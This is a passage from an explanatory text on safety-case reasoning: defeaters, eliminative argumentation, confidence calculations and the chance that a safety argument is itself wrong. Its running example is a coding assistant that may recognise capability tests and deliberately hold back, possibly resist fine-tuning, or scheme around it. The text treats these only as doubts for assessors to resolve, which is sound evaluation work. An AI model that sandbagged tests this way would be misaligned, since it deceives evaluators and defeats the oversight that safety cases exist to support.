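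The label depends partly on how the author wrote the argument. In the company's first tree, the log supported C3 directly, and the suspicion that the model held back undercut the step from the log to C3. Once the company added C3.2, the claim that the attempts drew out the model's full ability, the same suspicion became a reason to think C3.2 false. The labels are therefore most useful as reminders to check the claims, the evidence and the steps between them.

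### Counting doubts

Goodenough and colleagues based a method, eliminative argumentation, on defeaters. It develops an idea of Francis Bacon's. Confidence in a claim grows as people identify reasons for doubting it and remove them with evidence or further argument. A successful test is valuable only for the doubts it removes. Another 300 failed attempts by the coding assistant would help address the concern that the first 300 were too few, but not the concern that the model was holding back.

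Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a claim that the key markings on a medical device are unambiguous. The evidence is that an expert review of the keypad found no ambiguity and the logs show no user errors. They list six specific doubts about this evidence, including that the experts reviewed an old design and that the test users were not typical. They treat four of the doubts as removed and write the result as 4|6, which they read as "four out of six".

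The company could do the same for C3.

| Doubt about C3 | Status |
|---|---|
| The log covers an older model | Removed: the version numbers match |
| The log records some successes as failures | Removed: a second tester rescored every attempt |
| The tasks were impossible on the test computers | Removed: a human expert completed them there |
| The attempts ran out of time | Removed: longer attempts also failed |
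| The testers wrote poor instructions | Removed: outside experts rewrote them, with the same result |
| The model lacked ordinary hacking tools | Removed: the testers supplied them |
| The model refused when it could have succeeded | Removed: the testers used a version that does not refuse |
| The model recognised the tests and held back | Open |
| Fine-tuning would bring out the ability | Open |
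| 300 attempts are too few to reveal a rare success | Open |

The result is 7|10. Goodenough and colleagues insist that this is not a fraction to be read as 70 per cent, and that it has little or nothing to do with the probability that the claim is true. One reason is that the count gives every doubt the same weight, even though the possibility that the model held back could easily matter more than the seven removed doubts together.

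The count also depends on how finely the author divides the doubts. Suppose the company splits the doubt about wrongly recorded successes into three, for errors by the software, by the tester and in copying the results. It has removed all three, so the count becomes 9|12, or 75 per cent if read as a fraction. If it instead splits the doubt about holding back into three, the count becomes 7|12, or 58 per cent. The model and the evidence are the same in both cases, so the probability that C3 is true cannot have changed.

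A diligent critic can lower the ratio too. If a critic raises five new doubts and the company removes one of them, the count goes from 7|10 to 8|15, or from 70 to 53 per cent, even though the company now understands its argument better. A less thorough company that thought of only four doubts and removed them all would have 4|4, which counts as total confidence under the method. A regulator that set a pass mark for the ratio would therefore reward companies for not looking for doubts, or for adding 20 trivial, easily removed ones, which would turn 7|10 into 27|30.

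Goodenough and colleagues say that the denominator is "not so interesting" and that readers should focus on the doubts that remain. This is better advice, but the number of remaining doubts also rises when critics work harder, so readers have to look at what the doubts are.

Some testimony from industry suggests that the exercise is worthwhile. BlackBerry QNX, which sells an operating system for safety-critical products, used eliminative induction for a certification in 2018, after years of using GSN with probability networks. The company thought the new method made its safety case "more honest", because engineers could question the structure of the argument as well as the evidence. This is a vendor's opinion of its own work, and it doesn't show that the product became safer.

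### Refute, repair or accept

Assurance 2.0 keeps the ordinary positive argument and attaches defeaters to it. A reviewer can attach a defeater to any part of the diagram, even if it expresses only a vague feeling that something is missing. Under the rules in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), every claim is true, false or unsupported. An open defeater makes the claim it affects unsupported, along with every claim above it.

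If a reviewer objects to C3.2 because the model may have held back in tests, C3 and the top-level claim C0 also become unsupported, however good the rest of the tree is. Both claims could still be true, because a model that holds back in tests might still be unable to help a novice. The company then has three options.

The company can refute the defeater with an argument. For example, testers might fine-tune the model on similar tasks and find that its results do not improve. A critic can then attach a second defeater to the refutation, perhaps that the model resisted the fine-tuning, and the original doubt stays open until the company deals with the second defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues allow any number of levels but warn against a cascade in which each side merely denies what the other said. Each new defeater should raise a different concern.

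If the defeater is correct, the company has to repair the argument, the system or both. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who argues that a new light is fine because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are fine. The defeater is that these parts may work now but fail soon, so the electrician adds a branch to the argument that covers future failures. For the coding assistant, the company might replace the inability argument with a control argument by putting a monitor between the model and its users. It can keep the old defeater in the file as a comment so later readers know why the design changed.

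The company can also accept the defeater as a residual doubt if it judges the risk insignificant and justifies that judgement by both likelihood and impact. Under the rules, an accepted defeater counts as false, as a refuted one does, so the top-level claim can become true in the diagram while the doubt remains. This is reasonable for small doubts, since every real case has some. But a manager who only checks whether the case is "closed" cannot tell whether the company disproved the suspicion that the model held back or accepted it. The company has to make that clear in the written justification.

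*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies these rules to AI and adds that the order in which a team addresses defeaters can greatly change the amount of work. It makes sense to start with a doubt that could overturn the case. If the model did hold back, the company will have to rebuild that part of the argument, and time spent on smaller doubts about the old version may be wasted.

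### Defeater Cards

The three options still leave the author to decide how much to write down. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, June 2026) surveyed 46 papers and concluded that engineers mostly document defeaters in an ad hoc way, which makes the work hard to audit. It proposed a standard card for each defeater, based on 16 criteria. The author records which part of the argument the defeater affects, how people found it, why it matters and how severe it is. The card also records the expertise of those who examined the defeater, the conditions under which it arises, the measures taken against it and the remaining risk.

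Gohar and colleagues consider it especially important for authors to record why they dismissed a defeater, so that reviewers can check the dismissal. They also want authors to keep the exchange of challenges and replies, including the rejected arguments.

Suppose the company dismisses the suspicion that its model held back, because the model's written reasoning never mentions a test. An ordinary file might contain only the words "considered, not credible". On a card, the author would also have to state the assumption that a model that recognises a test will mention it in its written reasoning. A reviewer who knows about language models could then challenge that assumption. The author would also specify what should reopen the question, such as a new version of the model.

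One of the cards that Gohar and colleagues filled in concerns a small drone that must detect and avoid other aircraft. The safety argument assumed that combining several sensors would make detection more reliable. On the card, they note that combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify shared errors. They also note that the proposed fix is not available on all airframes and that the drone may still miss another aircraft.

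Gohar and colleagues demonstrated the cards on two systems and published 12 more from seven systems, but they leave broader tests and user studies to future work. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which an author omits, misclassifies or selects defeaters to make a case look robust. Writing a card for every trivial doubt would have this effect. They suggest third-party assessment as one remedy.

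### Defeaters written by language models

A language model can supply more doubts when an author runs out. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes a study in which a team had GPT-4 write defeaters for two existing safety cases, a 317-node case for a car's adaptive cruise control and a 506-node case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from damage by its own beam. The team gave the model nine fragments of argument and tried three kinds of prompt.

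Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) reanalysed the results in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*. They give the total as 171 defeaters in one place and 172 in another (75 for the car and 97 for CERN). Two reviewers had scored each defeater's description of what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. Each part scored 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if generic and 2 if specific and reasonable. One CERN defeater was that the argument relied entirely on a single system for detecting beam loss. It scored 2 for what and where but 1 for why, because the only reason given was that the system might fail.

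The scores were fairly high, but the two reviewers often disagreed about which defeaters were reasonable. For the "why" part of the 75 cruise-control defeaters, one reviewer gave the top score to 55 and the other to 50, but they gave the same score to only 42, about as many as chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. It was −0.02 here and at most 0.44 for any part of either case.

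Rohlinger and colleagues wanted to make the scoring cheaper and more consistent. They trained classifiers, mostly on defeaters that the two reviewers had scored alike, and tested them on those the reviewers had scored differently. They report an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

That figure is less impressive than it looks because it seems to count a prediction as correct if it matches either reviewer. The same classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69 when compared with each reviewer separately. It also gave higher scores than the reviewers did. It gave the top score to 40 of the 42 cruise-control defeaters in the test on the "why" part, while the reviewers gave it to 27 and 22. Rohlinger and colleagues report that the classifier agreed with the reviewers better than the reviewers agreed with each other, but they had chosen the test cases largely because the reviewers disagreed,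 which would tend to make a third scorer look consistent by comparison. The work shows that a machine can produce scores, but it gives little reason to trust them yet.

More fundamentally, neither the people nor the classifier measured whether a defeater had found a real flaw in the case, or how many real flaws GPT-4 had missed. Rohlinger and colleagues also cite Graydon's finding that such work tends to redefine defeaters as hazards or failure conditions, which are different from flaws in reasoning. Having a model write doubts is an easy way to get a longer list, and an engineer who reads it may notice something useful, but the list may still be incomplete.

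### Whether the list is complete

Suppose the company has listed doubts D₁ to Dₙ about the coding assistant and shown that all of them are false. To conclude that the top-level claim C0 is true, it needs one more premise:

¬C0 → (D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ … ∨ Dₙ)

The premise is that if the claim is false, it is false for one of the reasons on the list. Refuting individual entries does not support this premise, because the premise is about whether the list is complete. In their keypad diagram, Goodenough and colleagues include as an undercutting defeater the possibility that the engineers have not identified all the relevant design errors. The company could add a similar entry, but it could not remove it the way it removed the doubt about version numbers, because there is no record to check the list against.

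Goodenough and colleagues admit that people can always raise further doubts, and that most newcomers find this disturbing. They advise stopping when no further doubt seems credible. Two years later, in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (2015), Goodenough still described an eliminative argument as one that identifies all sources of doubt, though this can only be an aim. Rushby similarly concedes in *Indefeasible Assurance* that indefeasibility "more realistically" means that the assessor cannot imagine any information that would overturn the argument.

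The realistic version of the standard depends on which defeaters the assessor can think of. A team that has never heard of a model underperforming on purpose will find the standard easier to meet than a team that has. Confirmation bias makes this worse, because people who want to launch a model are less likely to think of reasons not to.

The Assurance 2.0 software treats every step as sound unless somebody attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this to having reviewers tick a box for each step, because a defeater records the reason for the doubt. But a step that several experts approved looks the same as one that nobody read.

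One reply is to search systematically. Bloomfield and colleagues compare finding defeaters to hazard analysis, though they leave the methods to a separate document. The company could go through its repaired tree part by part. The tree has six claims, one piece of evidence and three steps between levels, so a reviewer has ten places to check and knows what kind of defeater to look for at each. An auditor can confirm that somebody did this. The search helps less with branches that the author never drew, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede that a hazard analysis "can never be declared perfect". Gohar and colleagues suggest also using logs and past failures, where reviewers can find problems that nobody imagined.

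Another reply is to use several reviewers with different backgrounds. When two people search independently, the overlap between their lists also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. In Greenwell and colleagues' vertical-separation case, one reviewer marked 15 bad steps and the other 18, with about 4 in common. The first reviewer therefore found about 4 of the second's 18. If that reviewer found the same share of all the bad steps, there were about 68 in total, and the two together missed more than half. This estimate may be too high because one reviewer stopped marking a repeated fault, or too low because both reviewers are likely to notice obvious faults. It also leaves out faults that neither reviewer had the knowledge to see, so the reviewers' backgrounds matter as well as their number.

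Barrett and colleagues also suggest treating a decision maker's "felt unease" as a sign of a possible defeater that nobody has put into words. An executive who felt uneasy about the coding assistant would have to say so, and the engineers would try to find out why. This could bring out doubts that a checklist misses, if the executive is able to delay the launch.

The most ambitious reply is the counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case does not justify the decision. In their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby call for a systematic search for defeaters and hope that software will help build counter-cases. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) presents counter-cases as a way to reduce confirmation bias.

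A counter-case does not have to follow the author's tree. A critic of the coding assistant could start from the claim that a novice will use it to carry out a serious attack, and work backward to the steps required. The novice might borrow an engineer's account, get the model to write harmless-looking pieces of code, and assemble them with help from a second, less restricted model. Considering the first step would lead the critic to examine access controls, which checking the proxy tasks would never have done. If the company's own safety team writes the counter-case, though, the team may overlook the same things it missed before. Outside critics were able to raise defeaters and counter-cases against a Google DeepMind safety case only because the company had published it.

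## Confidence, and the chance that the argument itself is wrong

A company that has dealt with every defeater it could find may still be wrong about its top-level claim. Whoever decides on the launch will want to know how much doubt remains, preferably as a number. Some of the doubt is about the evidence, which may be too thin to establish the claim even if all the reasoning is right. Statistics offers good methods for estimating this doubt. The rest is about the reasoning, since a mistake in the argument could mean that the final number has little to do with the real risk. This doubt is often the larger of the two, but people have to estimate it roughly.

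### What 300 failed attempts can show

Let p be the probability that the coding assistant succeeds in any one attempt at a proxy task. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The log therefore supports the claim that the model succeeds in less than about 1% of attempts. After n attempts without a success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is approximately 3/n. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 1%, fewer than one in twenty such test runs would end without a success. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%, because that probability would also depend on what people knew about the model beforehand.

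A bound of 1% is not very reassuring, because a novice who makes 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 attempts without a success. A single success among them would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. Barrett and colleagues write of a "massive increase in rigour and evidence" between everyday reliability and the reliability of aviation. Testing alone cannot supply that increase because it would take too many attempts.

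The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 300 attempts were ten tasks tried 30 times each, and the model either can or cannot do a given task, the company has only ten independent results. The upper bound then rises from 1% to 26%, and it applies to the share of tasks the model can do. The calculation further assumes that the tests resemble what real users would try and that the model behaves in the tests as it does in use.

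A model that holds back when it recognises a test breaks this last assumption. The bound then applies only to the model's success rate on tasks it recognises as tests. Another 30,000 attempts of the same kind would not change that, but tests that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary work might.

### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how well evidence separates a claim from its alternatives. It divides the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false:

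P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help decide between the two. The updated odds on the claim are the original odds multiplied by the ratio. For example, if the odds are even and the ratio is 20, the updated odds are 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

The likelihood ratio for the 300 failures depends on which alternative the claim is compared with. If the claim is that the model cannot do the tasks at all, it was certain to fail every time. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts had a 4.9% chance of failing all 300, which gives a ratio of about 20. The ratio is 1.03 for a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and exactly 1 for a model that can do the tasks but always holds back in tests.

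With invented starting probabilities, the effect looks like this:

| Possibility | Before the tests | After 300 failures | After endless failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do the tasks | 60% | 84% | 86% |
| It succeeds once in 100 attempts | 30% | 2% | 0% |
| It can do them but holds back in tests | 10% | 14% | 14% |

The tests almost eliminate the second possibility. One of the two remaining explanations is that the model is holding back, so the probability of that goes up. More tests of the same kind could never raise confidence in the claim above 86%.

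High confidence after a test does not show that the test was good. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a software example with numbers they say they made up. Correct software passes the tests 98.53% of the time and incorrect software passes 33.07% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only about 3. Yet software that passes has a 99.49% probability of being correct. Most of that confidence comes from their assumptions, which imply a probability of about 98.5% before any testing. The ratio is low because the test oracle, the standard for deciding whether software has passed, is poor. When they add a requirement that the specification be easy to test, incorrect software passes only 13.33% of the time and the ratio rises to about 7.5.

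For this reason, Assurance 2.0 has assessors look at how far the evidence moved them as well as where they ended up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes two simple measures, named after Keynes and Eells. Eells's is the probability after the evidence minus the probability before it, or 24 percentage points for the 300 failures in the table. Keynes's is the logarithm of one divided by the other. There is also a rule for adding a second piece of evidence, E₂, to a first, E₁:

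P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The second piece of evidence helps most when it would be surprising given only the first piece but expected if the claim is true. Another 300 failures would add little, because everyone would already expect them. A failure by a version of the model that the testers had fine-tuned hard on the same tasks would add more, because it might surprise someone who suspected the model of holding back.

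Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold on any of these measures for how much evidence is enough, and experts still have to supply the probabilities.

### Combining confidence across subclaims

The repaired argument for the coding assistant rests on at least five subclaims, counting the one that nobody will later make the model more capable. If the company has 95% confidence in each, and the subclaims are independent, its confidence in all five together is

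0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Even if the subclaims are not independent, confidence in the conclusion has a lower limit. The conclusion can fail only if at least one subclaim is false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the doubts about each subclaim. With five subclaims and 5% doubt about each, that chance is at most 25%, so confidence is at least 75%. It can be as high as 95% if the subclaims are either all true or all false. These figures assume that the side-warrants hold, so any doubt about those warrants lowers confidence further.

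*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies both calculations to a small part of a cyber safety case. The claim is that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Three subclaims allow one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the model off. Each subclaim has a side-warrant, as does the step that joins them, which makes seven probabilities to combine. With made-up but not absurd values, multiplying the probabilities gives about 22% confidence in the claim, and adding up the doubts gives zero. To reach 95% by either method, each of the seven would have to be about 99.3%. The paper describes this as extremely difficult for claims about what people will do in future, and a full safety case has many more than seven components.

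The paper lists independence among the assumptions of both methods, but only multiplication needs it. A more serious problem is that each added claim with any doubt attached lowers the result, so a thorough author can score worse than a careless one, as with the count of removed doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier remedy was to let assessors raise the number by hand, which makes it harder for others to reproduce.

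Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use. They write that the results are always low and depend little on the particular argument. They now choose the calculation according to why the author split the claim into subclaims. For the same three subclaims, held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence, the choice of calculation makes a big difference to the result.

| How the subclaims support the main claim | Calculation | Confidence |
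|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, with unknown dependence | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers a different, equally weighted situation | Average the confidences | 85% |
| Each supports the whole claim, with complete overlap | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

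A reviewer should therefore ask which row applies before looking at the percentage, because an author who wants a high number has a reason to choose a lower row. The five subclaims about the coding assistant belong in the upper two rows, since the argument needs all of them. The seven-day claim belongs there too. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked it and found that multiplication was exactly right, because the confidence in each stage already assumes that the previous stages worked.

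Averaging confidence across subclaims needs particular care. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else, and confidence in the corresponding subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average, 90.5%, is the right overall figure if exactly one of the three situations will arise and each confidence figure is the chance of being safe in that situation. But it cannot be the probability that all three subclaims are true, which is at most 80%, the confidence in the weakest subclaim.

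### Where the numbers come from

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tests a way of using a language model to supply the probabilities at the bottom of the tree. Fifty copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played experts in 40 roles, gave estimates, saw a summary of the panel's answers and revised their own over up to five rounds. This procedure copies the Delphi method, a way of pooling the forecasts of human experts. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's users, meaning they more closely matched how often events happened.

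The team then asked the panel about eight defeaters to a published template for a cyber safety case. It gave 71% to the worry that cyber risks may outpace monitoring, and 19% to the worry that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. When the team repeated the exercise ten times, the answers typically varied by only four to seven percentage points. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but it is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because fifty copies of one model share the same gaps in knowledge and the defeaters, unlike the forecasting questions, had no known answers to compare with.

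Practitioners have been wary of such numbers for some time. In a study the same paper cites, researchers interviewed 19 people about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

The most thorough criticism is a NASA study, Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), which examined 12 proposed methods. Five used Bayesian networks, which model how the probability of one statement depends on others. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related ideas, which keep disbelief separate from lack of evidence, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced each proposer's own worked example where they could, then changed it to see whether the method still gave a sensible answer. They found counterexamples for nine of the 12. They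 could not test the other three this way, because two had no example they could reproduce and one had an unsuitable example, so no method passed.

Some of the methods hid missing or contrary evidence. For example, if a company has 99% confidence that it controls each of 20 hazards and no evidence about a twenty-first, the average is still 94%. A manager who sees only that average may not know there is a hazard left to investigate. Other results changed with arbitrary decisions about the scope of the hazards.

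The evidence for the methods was slight, and only two of the 12 had been assessed empirically. One was assessed in an experiment with 31 master's students, whose answers the researchers used both to set up the method and to judge it. The other was assessed in a survey of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation about it, 13 of whom agreed that it would make assessments of evidence more accurate. Graydon and Holloway concluded that all such methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

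Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new method avoids these counterexamples. Assessors apply it only after they have judged the argument logically sound, so a case with no evidence for one hazard should never reach the calculation. This is a good answer to the problem of missing evidence but a less good one for weak evidence, because averaging could still hide poor support for a hazard that narrowly passed the logical check.

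Words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. But NASA's managers relied on numerical risk estimates when they launched the space shuttle Challenger, while engineers had serious concerns that the numbers didn't reflect. Numerical confidence estimates seem most useful for comparing parts of a safety argument and finding the weak ones. There is little reason yet to treat the overall figure as the probability that the system is safe.

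### When the argument itself is wrong

An author who assigns 95% confidence to a side-warrant allows for an error they already suspect, but the calculation leaves out errors that nobody has noticed. An argument can account for only some of the ways it might fail, because accounting for all of them would take a second argument about the first, which could also be wrong.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine what this means for catastrophes that experts consider very unlikely. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument about its risk is sound. Either the catastrophe happens and the argument is sound, or it happens and the argument is not:

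P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first, so

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The figure in a safety document is P(X | A), the probability of harm (X) if the argument is sound (A), but the person deciding on the launch needs P(X), which also accounts for the chance that the argument is wrong.

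For the coding assistant, let X be a serious attack that the model makes possible within a year. The company's argument puts the risk at 1 in 10,000. A reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument contains a serious error, and that the risk would be 2% if it did. Then

P(X) = 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.000095 + 0.001 ≈ 0.0011

The total risk is about 1 in 900, eleven times the stated figure, and more than 90% of it comes from the second term. If the company gathered enough evidence to cut the stated risk to one in a million, the total would fall only to about 1 in 1,000. If it instead halved the chance of an error in the argument, the total would fall to about 1 in 1,700.

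The effect is greater for smaller stated risks. In Ord and colleagues' example, a study puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If the study has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is one in a thousand, the overall chance is just over one in a million. An argument that a catastrophe is impossible sets only P(X | A) to zero. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a talk by the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole from the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, would cause disaster. At that level the first term is negligible, and any realistic chance of a mistake determines the overall risk.

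When the stated risk is very small, an unknown error in the argument is far more likely to mean that the true risk is higher, because it can't be much lower. With a larger stated risk, allowing for error can lower the estimate. If the stated risk were 10%, the reviewer's allowance for error would reduce the total slightly, to 9.6%.

### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate the chance of error, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three parts. The theory is the general background knowledge, the model applies it to the case at hand, and the calculation gets a number out of the model. The first two need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is false but good enough for many calculations. If T, M and C mean that the theory and model are adequate and the calculation correct, and if calculation errors are independent of the rest, then

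P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

For the coding assistant, the theory might be that fine-tuning brings out hidden abilities. The model might be that the proxy tasks represent the real attacks, and the calculation might be the scoring of the log and the statistics. If these have a 2%, 2% and 1% chance of being wrong, respectively, the whole argument has a 4.9% chance of being wrong.

Calculation errors happen even when people try hard to avoid them. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Hospital studies suggest that staff give the wrong dose in 1 to 2% of drug administrations. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts do better, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest one error in a thousand simple calculations as a reasonable figure.

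Their example of a wrong model is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a lithium-7 reaction that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died. An example of a wrong theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He worked from the planet's temperature and how heat moves through rock, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat.

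The closest parallel to a safety case is the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator in the United States. Some people feared that the collider might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. The report relied heavily on a study based on the observation that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions in nature without destroying stars. The study put the risk below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in its argument. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is more than a million times the risk the study reported.

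The collider's safety argument did contain an error. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The case supports half of Ord and colleagues' point, because experts had missed a flaw in an important safety argument. But the conclusion held up, which shows that P(X | not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is unsound, can be very small.

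### Guessing the added terms

The formula's obvious weakness is that nobody knows what values to put in it. Retractions give a rough idea of P(not A). Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate is probably higher. The company with the coding assistant has no comparable record for arguments like its own. P(X | not A) is even harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea of its value for the Large Hadron Collider.

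The guesses matter a great deal. With a stated risk of 1 in 10,000, the total risk for the coding assistant varies like this:

| Chance that the argument is wrong | Risk in that case: 0.1% | Risk in that case: 2% | Risk in that case: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 910 |
| 5% | 1 in 6,900 | 1 in 910 | 1 in 200 |
| 20% | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 50 |

The highest value is nearly 200 times the lowest, so a critic could reasonably say that the method should not decide anything, and that a reviewer who dislikes a launch can choose the value in the bottom right corner of the table. However, leaving the terms out amounts to setting P(not A) to zero, which is also a guess, and a worse one than any in the table. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about expert estimates of catastrophic risk in general. They are often imprecise and contested, but when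 people cannot avoid a choice, even if they choose to do nothing, they have nothing better to work with.

The formula can also be used in reverse, starting from an acceptable level of risk, so that nobody has to state the unknown numbers directly. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues began with an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, so the chance of a serious error in the argument, multiplied by the chance of disaster given such an error, had to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one in 10,000 such arguments contained a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error had to be below 0.15%. They asked for an argument that it was that low, and thought that the collider's safety report should not be treated as final until someone had supplied one. Likewise, if the company with the coding assistant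 will accept a total risk of 1 in 5,000, and its argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, it has to show that the risk if the argument is wrong is below about 0.2%. It could point to things that work whether or not the argument is right, such as access controls and limits on what a novice could do with partial help.

Two more objections are weaker. The first is that the method might seem to forbid everything, including dropping a pencil, because no argument is certain. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. This reply does not help a developer whose model has a plausible way of causing harm. The second objection is that their paper could be wrong. They accept this, but calculate that even a reader who gives the paper a 10% chance of being right should raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

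### Independent lines of argument

Supporting the same conclusion with a second argument that does not depend on the first can reduce the chance of error. Engineers call this a multi-legged argument, and Bloomfield and the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood have studied how it affects confidence. The company might combine its inability argument with a control argument that relies on a monitor, so that the conclusion is still supported if one of the two is wrong.

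If each argument has a 5% chance of error and the errors are independent, both are wrong 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. But both may rely on the red team's list of attacks. Say there is a 2% chance that the list leaves out something important, which would defeat both arguments at once. For each to have a total error chance of 5%, each also needs about a 3.06% chance of failing for its own reasons when the list is good. The chance that both are wrong is then

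0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1%, more than eight times the independent figure. A third argument from the same list would barely help, because the total can never fall below 2%.

In the earlier calculation, if either argument alone would justify the figure of 1 in 10,000, and the risk is 2% when both are wrong, adding a second argument reduces the total risk from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 6,700 if the two are independent, but only to about 1 in 1,900 if they share the flaw. The company would do better to commission a second list from people who had not seen the first than to write a third argument.

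Estimating the overlap is difficult, and the methods for doing it can also go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which testing leaves a 5% doubt that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated analysis leaves a 10% doubt. Multiplying the doubts gives 0.5%, or 99.5% confidence. They then multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, and get 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when its independence is in doubt. But 89.5% is lower than the 95% that testing gave by itself, and adding a second check should not lower confidence. If the two methods overlap completely, the 95% from testing should still stand. Weighting the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

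Giddings and Mangano's safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider is a good example of how to combine arguments, because each one covers a way in which the previous one could fail. First, several physical theories imply that any black hole the collider produced would decay at once. If such black holes are stable instead, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they lose their charge, the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars shows that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly do not exist. Ord and colleagues praise this design but note that the physical theories behind it could all be inadequate together.

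They also recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and checking whether a method that predicts rare disasters also predicts the right number of smaller, more common ones. A company could run the second check by comparing its forecasts of minor misuse with what its monitors record. They also suggest dividing the assessors into a blue team that tries to estimate the risk objectively and a red team that tries to show that the danger is real. The teams would criticise each other's work over several rounds.

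## Criticism as a standard: the argument and the evidence

Ord and colleagues recommend a red team to check an argument that somebody else has built. Some philosophers of science go further and make criticism the standard. They think we should trust an argument because it has survived serious attempts to refute it, and that a tidy structure or a respected author adds little. How well this standard works for safety arguments depends largely on how often critics find the errors that are there. Researchers have measured this, at least for scientific papers.

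### Popper's question

The philosopher Karl Popper thought "How do you know?" was the wrong question. In *On Sources of Knowledge and Ignorance*, he imagines somebody who doubts a report in *The Times* that the Prime Minister is coming back to London early. Tracing the report to its source leads to the editor, then to a telephone call, then to whoever took the call, and then to that person's reasons for thinking the voice belonged to an official. Each answer relies on further knowledge that needs a source of its own, so the search never ends. A sensible doubter would instead ring the Prime Minister's office and ask.

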